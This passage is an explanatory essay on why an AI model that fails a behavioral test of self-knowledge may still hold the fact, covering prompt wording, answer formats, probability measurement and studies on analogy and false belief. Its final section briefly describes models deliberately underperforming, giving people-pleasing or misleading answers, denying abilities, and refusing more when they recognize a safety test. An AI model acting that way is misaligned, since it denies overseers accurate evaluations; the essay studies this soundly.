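# Misreading a language model's behavioral task failure as missing self-knowledge

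## Why does failing a self-knowledge task not prove ignorance?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* describes how developers build one in stages. They first train the program on a vast body of text, usually from the internet, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They then train it to respond to instructions in a conversation, for instance with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer. Researchers call this later stage post-training. The text given to the finished model, whether a question, an instruction or a whole document, is the prompt.

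A self-fact is a fact about a model that the model itself can state or use, such as which company trained it, which tasks it can do, or what nobody has told it. Researchers check for self-facts with verbal tests, which ask the model to state the fact, or with behavioral tests, which the model passes only by acting in a way that depends on the fact. A model that fails a behavioral test may lack the fact, or it may have the fact and fail because of something else in the task. The score alone rarely shows which. A developer who assumes the model lacks the fact may rule out behavior that a different prompt would elicit.

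Two tests can check whether a model knows that company X trained it. The verbal test asks, "Which company trained you?" The behavioral test gives the instruction "If company X trained you, answer in French; otherwise answer in English", followed by an unrelated question, such as the boiling point of water. A model may well answer "X" on the verbal test but reply in English on the behavioral one. Perhaps post-training taught it only a stock phrase about its maker. Or perhaps it knew the fact but failed to use it when choosing which language to answer in.

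### The steps behind one French answer

For the French answer to appear, six things have to go right.

1. **Storage.** The fact that company X trained the model has to sit in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or somewhere in the prompt.
2. **Recognition.** Nothing about boiling water calls for the fact. The model has to treat "if company X trained you" as a condition to check.
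3. **Retrieval.** The condition has to bring up the link between company X and the model that is answering now. Training text may hold far more about some rival's assistant.
4. **Inference.** The model has to match the company in the condition with the company it has retrieved, and take the branch that leads to French.
5. **Willingness.** No trained tendency may block the result. Post-training may have taught the model to deflect questions about its maker, or always to reply in the user's language.
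6. **Output.** The answer has to arrive in a form that the scorer accepts. A French sentence with an English translation after it may count as a failure.

The direct question requires less of the model. It names the fact to report, so the model doesn't have to recognize which fact is relevant, and there is no conditional to work through.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the extra steps can lower the score. Suppose that the model has the fact, and that each of the five steps after storage succeeds 90% of the time once the earlier steps have succeeded. The model then completes all five steps 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. Suppose also that half of the test items name company X, half name some other company, and the model picks a language at random whenever a step fails. Those random picks are right half the time, so the model scores 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.5, or about 80%. If each step succeeds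 only 70% of the time, the model completes all five just 17% of the time and scores about 58%.

| Success at each of the five steps | Whole chain completed | Expected score with guessing | Chance of 32 or more right in 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 89% | almost certain |
| 90% | 59% | 80% | almost certain |
| 80% | 33% | 66% | about 70% |
| 70% | 17% | 58% | about 25% |
| 60% | 8% | 54% | about 10% |
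| Fact absent | none | 50% | about 3% |

The last column uses 32 because a conventional one-sided test at the 5% level requires at least 32 correct answers out of 50 to conclude that a model does better than guessing. A model that knows the fact and completes each step 70% of the time would score below 32 in three out of four runs. The tester would need a little over 200 trials to reliably detect that it does better than guessing.

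The same arithmetic shows how strongly a failure counts as evidence of ignorance. Say the model gets 26 out of 50, which looks like chance. If the tester has good reason to think a model that knows the fact would complete each of the other five steps 90% of the time, this result favors ignorance by more than ten thousand to one. If the true rate per step is 70%, it favors ignorance by only about 1.5 to one. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how reliable the other five steps are, which the score alone doesn't show.

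A model can also score differently on the two tests even though its stored knowledge is the same. To answer the direct question, it must still retrieve the fact, be willing to state it, and produce an acceptable output. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, the model completes all three 34% of the time, twice its rate for the whole French chain. A tester who saw it name company X in one trial out of three, but switch to French on cue in one out of six, could easily mistake the gap for a difference between real and parroted knowledge.

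Real models will be messier than this. Errors probably cluster, since one unlucky wording can make several steps fail at once, so repeating the same prompt 50 times does not give 50 independent trials. The guessing assumption also matters. A model that never guesses and falls back on English whenever the chain breaks still averages 58% at 70% per step, but it scores 17% on the items that name company X and 100% on the others. Someone who looked only at the items that name company X would see a score far below chance and might conclude that the model has the wrong company stored.

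### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have faced this problem with people for decades. In his 1965 book on syntax, Noam Chomsky separated competence, what a speaker's internal knowledge makes possible, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. The psychologist Chaz Firestone illustrates the distinction in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). A native English speaker may say "swimmed", and most native speakers lose track of a sentence that nests one relative clause inside another. Limits on memory and attention explain both errors, so neither shows that the speaker doesn't know English grammar. But when someone who speaks only English cannot follow a Mandarin sentence, the knowledge is missing.

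Firestone's two longer cases show how researchers have distinguished a lack of knowledge from an obstacle to showing it. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor motor control, so psychologists measured where they look instead of what they do with their hands. Infants who watch a puppet show stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along, though this depends on the assumption that a long stare means surprise. The other case concerns language. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts are badly suited to English sounds, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax,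 even with the vocal obstacle removed. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to say that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

He wants the same treatment for machines. Humans and machines work under different constraints. An image classifier often has to choose from a fixed set of labels, while a person can name the object in any words. A fair comparison equalizes such constraints before anyone concludes that a difference in behavior reflects a difference in knowledge.

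If competence means internal knowledge in the sense in which people have it, then applying the term to a language model already assumes that the model has such knowledge. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024) avoid this assumption in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* by redefining both competence and performance. Performance is how closely a system's behavior comes to some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. With these definitions, we can ask whether a model could have answered in French without first settling whether it knows anything in the human sense. However, conditions are not ideal for testing whether a model has a fact if they supply that fact. For example, a prompt that states which company trained the model would produce the French answer even from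 a model that never had the fact.

Psychologists who study people use the distinction between performance and competence in both directions, because a student can succeed without competence by cheating or fail despite it by panicking. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models use it almost exclusively to explain away successes. They suspect the motive is a respectable wish to avoid seeing human qualities in software. They give no count of papers to support "almost exclusively", and some of the work they cite does examine failures carefully. The philosopher Cameron Buckner similarly argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that critics of AI examine the machine's score closely but hardly look at how researchers chose and scored the human comparison. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026)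 teaches that one failed test does not prove an ability is absent, any more than one passed test proves it is present. Its example is a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question.

### Three kinds of auxiliary factor

An auxiliary factor is anything outside the ability under test that can make a capable system fail. Millière and Rathkopf use "auxiliary oversight" to mean the assumption that a model's failure always shows that it lacks the competence. They object to the word "always". Their first examples involve animals and people. An animal may ignore a mark on its forehead when it looks in a mirror because it does not care about the mark, even though it can represent itself. A bilingual child may stumble in a vocabulary test because the word from the other language interferes. A student may fail to solve a problem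 in her head but solve it at once with pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor for language models.

**Auxiliary task demands** are things a task requires beyond the ability it is meant to test. Millière and Rathkopf take their example from work by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank on grammar. A researcher can ask a model which of two sentences is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and have it reply with a number. The researcher can also skip the question and check which sentence the model assigns the higher probability. The probability check often gives the better result, because the question also requires the model to judge the sentences explicitly, which tracking grammar does not require. Millière and Rathkopf conclude that an extra requirement is a real demand if it lowers performance, and that it is auxiliary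 if it is conceptually independent of the ability under test.

Unequal demands can also distort comparisons between people and models. One study found that humans beat language models on deeply nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the humans had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. Once he gave the models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as the humans or better. The conditional in the French test is a similar demand, because turning "if X, then French" into French is a separate ability from knowing who trained the model. The answer format can be another.

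**Test-time computational bottlenecks** are limits on how much computing a model does before it answers. Many models do better when they first write out their reasoning, and Millière and Rathkopf cite work in which a larger budget of reasoning tokens raised the same model's scores on hard mathematics and science questions. In another of their examples, an experimental model could run its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. Researchers gave it a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few passes the model preferred "jars", and after more passes it preferred "glow sticks". The weights and the sentence had not changed, so the model already had the knowledge it needed about jars and glow sticks, and its early error came from too little computation.

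The French test is more exposed to this problem than the direct question, because the first word of the answer commits the model to a language. A model that answers immediately must complete recognition, retrieval and inference before it writes anything.

**Mechanistic interference** occurs when a network has learned a way to solve a problem but another process inside it gets in the way. The evidence comes from networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Such a network can form a general algorithm and still do badly on new sums, because answers it memorized earlier in training interfere until a later "cleanup" phase removes them. Even a fully trained network can contain both a general algorithm and a cruder one that spoils some of its answers. A trained habit of replying in the user's language might similarly interfere with the French test. This is a guess by analogy,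 and findings about addition in a purpose-built network may not apply to what a chatbot knows about its maker.

### A dispute over what counts as auxiliary

Researchers can disagree about whether a demand is "auxiliary". The best-documented dispute of this kind is about letter-string analogies. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say that i j k l becomes i j k m. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, did better than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these problems, even though the model had no practice on the task. They concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model.

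Critics suspected that GPT-3 relied on the alphabet's usual order, which appears often in its training text. Hodel and West (2023), in their *Response*, reshuffled the alphabet, printed the new order in the prompt and posed the same kinds of problem, with some larger jumps between letters. GPT-3 did much worse than people. Lewis and Mitchell, in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), ran a similar test and also found a drop in performance. In their view, a system that grasps analogies in general should do equally well whatever the order of the letters.

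Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the critics had measured something else. They argued that solving a problem in a scrambled alphabet requires converting letters into positions, and that language models are notoriously bad at counting. They let a version of GPT-4 write and run small programs. Without being told to, it used them to look up the position of each letter, and it did about as well as the roughly 200 human participants. Without the programs, GPT-4 did far worse than the humans. The errors also fit the counting explanation. On one type of problem, the version with code solved only one problem in ten, the only one where it had used code to measure the gap between letters.

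Webb and colleagues told the plain GPT-4 to answer without explanation. The version that could run code was free to write as much as it liked, and it usually reasoned at length before answering. When it would not commit to an answer, they reran it until it did. The experiment is good evidence that some auxiliary factor was holding GPT-4 back, but it does not isolate counting, because the two versions also differed in how much room they had to reason.

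Lewis and Mitchell disagreed that solving the problems requires working out, for example, that b is the sixth letter of a scrambled alphabet. They say it requires understanding what "next" means in an unfamiliar alphabet, which is what the task was meant to measure. In a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), they gave 263 people and three GPT models problems in 28 scrambled alphabets, with between 2 and 20 letters out of place, and in "alphabets" of invented symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over the ordinary and altered alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. Human accuracy stayed fairly level across alphabets while the models' accuracy fell, though everyone did badly on the hardest problems. To check whether the models understood the new alphabets, Lewis and Mitchell also asked them which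 letter comes next or before. GPT-4 always gave the right next letter and gave the right preceding letter 97% of the time, even where letters had moved.

Another of their results is harder to attribute to counting. In a grid of digits with one empty cell, GPT-4 found the missing entry 81% of the time when the empty cell came last, but 48% of the time when it could be anywhere. People scored 72% and 77%. GPT-4 correctly located the empty cell in all nine cases. A defender of the model might still answer that a blank at the end turns the problem into predicting the next token, the one thing training prepares a model for, and that moving the blank removes this advantage. A critic would say that an ability that depends on this advantage is not general.

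The argument continued after Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) published a peer-reviewed reply in *PNAS Nexus* under the same title. Millière and Rathkopf lean towards their view, arguing that people may not number the letters but must keep track of how many steps to take, and can look back at the printed alphabet as they do so. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, offers a third reading, attributing the drop to trouble with retrieving, abstracting and re-representing the relations. Those are parts of analogy itself, so on that account the drop does not come from an auxiliary failure.

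By this point the parties agree on most of the numbers but disagree about what "analogical reasoning" includes. Experiments can test the first part of the criterion, whether keeping track of an unfamiliar order lowers performance. The second part, whether keeping track of that order is conceptually independent of analogy, depends on the definition one starts from, so more trials will not settle it. It is also unclear which system the competence belongs to, since GPT-4 with a code tool is a different system from GPT-4 alone. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a capacity missing from a bare model can arise once it has tools.

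A test of whether a model knows a fact about itself also requires other abilities, and it can be unclear which of them count as part of knowing the fact. Few people would say that knowing who trained you includes the ability to write French without adding an English translation. Drawing an inference from an "if" clause also seems separate. Recognizing when the fact is relevant is harder to classify. A person who can state her blood type, but doesn't realize it matters when a nurse hangs the wrong bag of blood, knows the fact in some sense. Still, a tester could reasonably hold that noticing when a fact about oneself matters is a large part of self-knowledge.

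### Knowledge that never guides action

A serious objection to this approach is that if a model reliably produces the sentence "Company X trained me" but never behaves accordingly, one could say that it lacks self-knowledge in the sense that matters. Van Duijn and colleagues collect cases that support this objection. Models have correctly defined a rhyme scheme such as ABAB and then failed to apply it, in ways that no human who could give the definition would. Some researchers call this "Potemkin understanding", after the villages that were only facades. For models of the physical world, van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a weak sense, in which one can read a fact from the model's internal activity, from a strong sense, in which the model is also coherent, uses the fact to produce its behavior and generalizes to new situations. Applied to self-facts, the objection is that only the strong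 sense counts as self-knowledge.

The objection is right for some purposes. If someone runs a model with a fixed prompt, no tools and a fixed task, and wants to know only whether it will act on a fact about itself in that setting, then enough failures answer the question, whatever caused them.

A model that lacks self-knowledge and a model that has it but doesn't use it can fail the same test, yet behave differently in other settings. If a model fails the French test, a tester might try something new to see which is the case.

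| New condition | If the fact is not stored | If the fact is stored but unused |
|---|---|---|
| Ask outright which company trained the model | No better than a guess among well-known companies | Often names company X |
| Let the model write reasoning tokens before it answers | Score stays at chance | Score may rise |
| Show solved examples of the same "if" format about unrelated facts | Score stays at chance | Score may rise |
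| State in the prompt that company X trained the model | Score rises, if the later steps work | Score rises, if the later steps work |

The middle two rows provide the strongest evidence because neither condition tells the model who made it. If the score rises there, the model must already have had that information. Stating the fact in the prompt can't show whether the model already knew it, but it does test whether the model can complete the other steps. If the model still answers in English after the prompt says that company X trained it, the original failure didn't show whether the model had stored the fact. A correct answer in the top row may not show self-knowledge either, because a model that always names the most talked-about AI company will be right if that company happens to have trained it.

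Studies of other kinds of knowledge show that a model can fail a task even when it has the relevant knowledge. Models that have learned from text that A is B often cannot say that B is A. For example, they may name a celebrity's parent but fail to name the celebrity when given the parent. Yet van Duijn and colleagues report that models reverse the relation without difficulty when both facts are in the prompt. The fact is stored in the weights, but the model can retrieve it in only one direction. That could bear on the French test, where the model has to get from the company to itself, while the direct question goes from the model to the company.

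*ReasoningWeekly* (2025) gives a second case, using 69 word puzzles that OpenAI's o1 had solved but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, never had. When R1 was shown a correct answer next to a wrong one, it picked the correct one 95.65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The paper concludes that R1 had the knowledge it needed and failed to generate the answer. A weaker conclusion is safer, because checking an answer can be easier than finding one, and the correct answers came from a different model, so something in their style may have given them away. Even so, a system with none of the relevant knowledge would not be right 19 times out of 20, and testing only whether R1 could generate answers would not have revealed that knowledge.

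Anyone who claims that a model has stored a fact but isn't using it needs to specify, before testing, the conditions under which the knowledge would show. Otherwise, they can excuse every failure by adding another auxiliary factor. Infants who seemed to lack knowledge showed it when psychologists changed the measure, but the chimpanzee Nim never showed syntax despite years of sign language training.

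## Can the wording or answer format cause the failure?

The prompt is the easiest thing to change after a failed test. In the French test, the wording can cause a failure if the model takes "you" to mean something other than itself, or if it doesn't realize that the instruction requires a fact about itself. The answer format can cause a failure if the model gives the right answer in a form that the scorer rejects.

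### What "you" refers to

Suppose a bank builds an assistant called Ava on a model that company X trained. The bank's system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation, tells the model that it is Ava. A tester then types, "If company X trained you, answer in French." The reply should be in French if "you" means the trained model, but English is defensible if it means Ava, because the bank made Ava. The sentence also resembles a line from a logic puzzle or a role-playing game, where the setup determines who "you" refers to.

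| Question | The trained model | The assistant character | A player in a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which company made you? | Company X | The bank | Whichever company the game names |
| Can you search the web? | Not on its own | Yes, if the bank's app has a search tool | As the rules allow |
| What is the latest event you know about? | Something near the end of its training data | Possibly today's news, through the search tool | An event in the story |

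In their discussion of consciousness, van Duijn and colleagues argue that a model always acts as a character. The same model can play characters that claim to be conscious and characters that deny it, so they treat a character's reports as poor evidence about the model. The same caution applies when the report is wrong. If the character Ava answers that the bank made it, a tester who marks this as ignorance is judging the character's answer by a fact about the model. A base model, which has had no post-training, doesn't have a settled assistant character. It continues whatever document it is given, and "you" could be anyone the document addresses.

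A tester can check whether the pronoun contributes to the failure by replacing it with a description, as in "If company X trained the language model that is writing this reply, answer in French." If the score rises, the pronoun was probably part of the problem. Wrong answers can also help show whether the model misread the question. A model that doesn't know who trained it should guess, perhaps by naming the most famous AI company, whereas one that keeps answering "the bank" is probably answering a different question.

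### Whether the instruction calls for a self-fact

The French instruction states its condition, but other behavioral tests leave the model to work out that a fact about itself matters. A prompt might contain one passage headed "Instructions for models trained by company X" and another headed "Instructions for models trained by company Y", followed by an ordinary question. A model that knows who trained it could still treat both passages as background text, or follow whichever came last.

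*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) measures how much a cue like this matters in the false-belief test, which checks whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. The researchers ran 192 versions of the test on 17 open-weight models. In one story, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. Ed sees her do it in some versions but not in others. The story ends with an unfinished sentence, and the researchers checked whether the model gave "hall" or "study" a higher probability as the next word. The ending "Ed goes to get the keys from the..." leaves the model to infer that Ed's belief matters, while "Ed thinks the keys are in the..." makes this explicit.

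The table gives accuracy for base versions of OLMo 2, an open model family. The last two columns average accuracy over the two kinds of story, so a model that always named the same place would score 50%.

| Parameters | Ed didn't see: "goes" | Ed didn't see: "thinks" | Ed saw: "goes" | Ed saw: "thinks" | Average: "goes" | Average: "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% | 51% | 52% |
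| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% | 52% | 63% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% | 72% | 56% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% | 79% | 67% |

Someone who tested the 7-billion model only with "goes", and only on stories where Ed missed the move, would see a score of 4% and conclude that the model can't represent a mistaken belief. With "thinks" instead, it scores 56% on those stories. The same change raises the 13-billion model's score on those stories from 54% to 94%, but lowers its score on stories where Ed was watching from 90% to 19%, so its average falls from 72% to 56%. With "thinks", the 13-billion model mostly names the place where the keys used to be, whatever Ed saw, which largely explains its 94%.

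Kouwenhoven and colleagues explain the habit by how people use the verb. Someone who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" often means that Alex may be wrong, and would otherwise say "knows". To test this, they computed the difference in internal activity between the "thinks" and "goes" versions of the stories, then added it to a post-trained 7-billion-parameter model while it read the "goes" versions. As their explanation predicts, accuracy rose on stories where Ed missed the move and fell on stories where he saw it. The wording could be interfering with real reasoning, so they don't conclude that the models lack an understanding of other minds. But they argue that a model deserves credit only if it succeeds both when the character knows about the move and when he doesn't.

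The same rule applies to the French test. If a new wording makes the model answer in French more often, the tester has to check whether French also increased on the items that name some other company. If it increased on every item, the wording has only made the model more likely to answer in French in general.

### Answers that the scorer cannot read

A model can also choose the right answer and be marked wrong because of how it writes that answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests 29 models on questions such as whether "Savir must be at the party" implies that he probably is. For the open-weight models, the scoring program read the first token of the reply as "Yes" or "No" and classified anything else as "Uncertain". Qwen 3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, failed to follow the yes/no format in up to 96% of its replies. At that rate,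 a model that knew every answer could score only about 4%, and the results would list most of its replies as "Uncertain".

The researchers dealt with this by restricting that model's output to the two permitted words. They point out that it could still choose either one, so the restriction did not create the bias they report in its answers. That is a fair defense, but the restriction also forces an answer from a model that might otherwise have given neither. If "Yes" and "No" together had a tiny share of the probability, the choice between them may mean little.

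*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tells models to reply with only the letter of the correct option, and a pattern-matching program looks for that letter. If the program can't find one, a second language model judges the reply against the expected answer. This should allow a correct reply such as "the second one" to get credit, but a judge that has seen the expected answer may wrongly mark a vague reply correct. A tester who uses a judge on self-facts could check for this by including replies from a model that has no access to the fact and counting how often the judge marks them correct.

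A model can also fail a task because the required output is improbable. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Thomas McCoy and others in which GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a probable sentence, but 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. Reasoning models do much better on such tasks, though the probability of the answer still affects them. A French reply to an English question is unusual, so the French test probably has a similar problem. A fairer version would use two ordinary outputs, such as beginning with "Sure" or "Certainly", and swap which one goes with which company halfway through.

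### Which answers the test permits

The list of permitted answers can also create or remove an apparent gap between what a model reports about itself and how it acts. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the stated and revealed preferences of 24 models across 16 values, including truthfulness and privacy. For stated preferences, they asked each model to choose between pairs of values in the abstract. For revealed preferences, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which it had to pick an action. They then ranked the values each way and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if one ranking reverses the other.

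When models had to choose a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between their answers to the two varied widely. For Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, it was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When neutral answers were allowed in both parts, the correlation for many models dropped to around zero or below.

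The protocol also changed how self-consistency related to general capability. Among the 16 models with a capability score, more capable models were more self-consistent under the middle protocol (a rank correlation of 0.58), but not under the other two (−0.2 and −0.04). A researcher could therefore report that self-consistency improves with capability, or that it doesn't, depending on which answers the models were allowed to give.

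Much of this comes from the researchers leaving neutral answers out of the rankings. Models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the abstract questions. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so if a model is neutral on 90% of them, only 12 pairs remain to rank all 16 values. Mahajan and colleagues think that the neutral option filters out weak preferences and leaves the firm ones, which would explain the rise to 0.7. That is plausible, but it doesn't make 0.7 the true figure, because a model's words and actions may differ mainly on the weak preferences that were filtered out.

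Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt and ran the dilemmas again. This resembles a supplied-fact control, because the model no longer had to retrieve its own ranking. A few small models improved modestly, but many became less consistent, including all of Anthropic's Claude models. So for those models, failure to retrieve the ranking can't have been the only cause of the gap. The long list of values may have been hard to apply. They cite earlier work in which a similar prompt improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. Preferences are also an imperfect stand-in for self-facts such as the developer's name, because there is no independent record of what a model prefers.

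### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

One way to avoid many of these problems is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to words or sentences instead of asking it anything, as in the test of "Every child has studied" against "Every child have studied".

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared reading a model's probabilities directly with prompting it for a judgment in words. They tested six models that are now long out of date: three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The four tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, decide which of two events is more likely (such as an archer releasing an arrow or an interview), judge whether a single sentence was good English, and pick the better of two sentences.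 They tried three prompts for each task.

The direct method gave the best result almost every time, with a few exceptions such as the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted final words best when given an explicit instruction. Models that did better than chance on grammar improved when the prompt showed them both sentences at once. The prompted answers agreed less with the probabilities as the prompt became less like plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a failure on this kind of prompt can't be conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge.

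Hu and Levy were responding to arguments that drew large conclusions from prompting. The linguist Roni Katzir had asked ChatGPT to compare sentences and argued that a language model's behavior directly reflects its competence, because the model always computes the same probabilities from the same text and extra time doesn't help it. Hu and Levy proposed that competence should mean the information in the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, and performance should mean what it does when prompted. Katzir's point about time is weaker now that models can write reasoning tokens, but he was right that a prompted answer also comes from the model's probabilities, given a different text. Measuring competence on plain sentences makes sense for grammar, because these models learned to predict ordinary text. There is no equally obvious choice of text for testing whether a model knows a fact about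 itself.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked which models' performance the extra demands reduce most. They tested 13 base models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For completing digit patterns and solving trick questions, they compared having the model produce an answer with having it choose from a fixed set. For word prediction and grammar, they compared prompting the model with reading its probabilities directly.

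For the tasks that they scored as right or wrong, they calculated a "demand gap" from the accuracy p in each condition:

gap = ln(p_easy / (1 − p_easy)) − ln(p_hard / (1 − p_hard))

Here "easy" means the condition with fewer extra demands. A model that is right 80% of the time when choosing an answer and 60% when producing one has a log-odds gap of 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98. On this scale, a rise from 89% to 99% is larger than a rise from 50% to 60%, although both are 10 percentage points.

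The gap shrank as models got larger, and the effect was statistically significant for digit patterns (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, narrowly, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for the trick questions. In one of these questions, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat therefore costs $1.50, but the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer, $3. The Pythia family showed little change with size on the first two tasks or on grammar. Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model at ten points in its training, on digit patterns and word prediction. The ability appeared earlier on the less demanding tests.

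Other things being equal, a small model's failure on a prompted test is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than a large model's failure on the same test. The study covered only base models no larger than 70 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how far this extends to current systems. Choosing from a list also isn't always easier than producing an answer. Hu and Frank mention work by Peter West and colleagues in which models were better at producing answers, and suggest that the wrong options in that work were deliberately misleading.

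Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that a base model that can't answer a false-belief test in the required format may still show the competence in its probabilities. They cite a study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the textbook. The claim is plausible, and Hu and Frank's findings on grammar and word prediction support the general idea. However, Kouwenhoven and colleagues scored every model by its probabilities and never asked for a prompted answer, so their data can't show a base model failing on format. The data do show that probabilities are also sensitive to wording, since the 4% and 56% scores for the 7-billion-parameter model were both read directly from its probabilities.

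### What probabilities can show about a self-fact

In the French test, a tester could measure the probability that the reply opens with a French word. Suppose it is 2% when the instruction names company X and 0.1% when it names company Y. The model would fail nearly every item that names company X because it would almost always answer in English, yet naming X instead of Y would make a French opening about twenty times as likely. That would be a reason to think the model has stored the fact, but too weakly for it to control the reply.

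The company's name alone could also make French more likely, for example if company X is Mistral, which is based in Paris. The tester can swap the languages, so that company X is paired with English, and can add a negative control such as "If company X trained the robot in this story, answer in French." If the name has the same effect in the control, where the condition isn't about the model, self-knowledge isn't the cause.

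Comparing the probabilities of "Company X trained me" and "Company Y trained me" has a similar weakness. One sentence may be more probable only because it appeared more often in the training text, and it is again unclear who "me" refers to.

Measuring a model's probabilities directly doesn't always give a higher score than prompting it. When Hu and Levy tested a GPT-3.5 model on pairs of Mandarin sentences, its accuracy was 0.6 when measured from probabilities and 0.8 when measured from prompts. They suggest that the model, which OpenAI had optimized for English, needed some surrounding Chinese text. Running both methods is safer than assuming that one reveals everything the other does.

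Scoring a model by its probabilities may also give it credit for information it can't use. A 2% chance of French is close to a no if the question is whether Ava will switch languages for a customer tomorrow, but it is a serious problem for a developer's claim that the model can't tell who trained it.

This kind of measurement has not been possible on many closed models. Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities for its chat models. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI also stopped letting users get the probability of any chosen token from one of its remaining GPT-3.5 models. Hu and Frank used only open models for the same reason. When a provider doesn't share token probabilities, a tester can estimate them by randomly sampling many replies to the same prompt. With the invented figures above, 300 replies per condition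 would include about six in French for company X and usually none for company Y. This works only if the provider's software doesn't discard unlikely tokens before sampling.

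## Can a model know the fact and withhold or deny it?

A model can read the French instruction correctly, work out that company X trained it, and still answer in English because its post-training or prompt favors a different reply. This can result from refusal, a trained habit of denial, an assigned persona or a competing goal. The examples that follow are invented.

A refusal is the easiest case to recognize. A tester gives the French instruction and asks for the boiling point of water. The model replies, in English, that it can't discuss how its developer trained it. The tester can't tell from this reply whether the model knows the fact, because the model never attempted the task.

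A model trained to deny having preferences can give a definite answer that its behavior contradicts. A tester writes, "If you prefer writing about the sea to writing about cities, write a poem about the sea; otherwise write 'none'." The model writes "none" and explains that, as an AI, it has no preferences. Yet when the tester asks twenty times for a poem on either subject, eighteen of the poems are about the sea.

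A persona can conflict with a true fact about the model even when the model knows what "you" refers to. Suppose the bank's system prompt says that the bank built Ava and that Ava must never name another company. The tester addresses "the language model that is writing this reply", and Ava still answers in English. If the model answers in French once the tester removes the system prompt, then it knew the fact but didn't use it while playing Ava.

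A model can have competing goals even when it hasn't been assigned a role. Suppose a user says she trusts only company Y's assistants and is relieved to be using one, then gives the French instruction about company X. A model that has learned to please people may answer in English. Safety training can similarly lead a model to deny an ability. Told to begin with "Certainly" if it could write a convincing scam email and "Sure" if it couldn't, a capable model may choose "Sure" because admitting the ability resembles an offer to help. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, report that models that recognize a safety test tend to refuse more, and that recognition and refusal overlap inside the model. A model might also underperform deliberately if a low score served some other aim.

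### Refusals and wrong answers

A scorer who marks every reply except French as wrong can't tell any of these causes from ignorance. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, show how misleading this can be, although their study is not about self-knowledge. They trained small neural networks on simulated patients to predict who would die after a type of bleeding around the brain. One network's training records left out many deaths among women farmers over 65. Liu and Yang put the network's weights in a prompt and asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to find the group whose predicted risk was off, or to repair the network.

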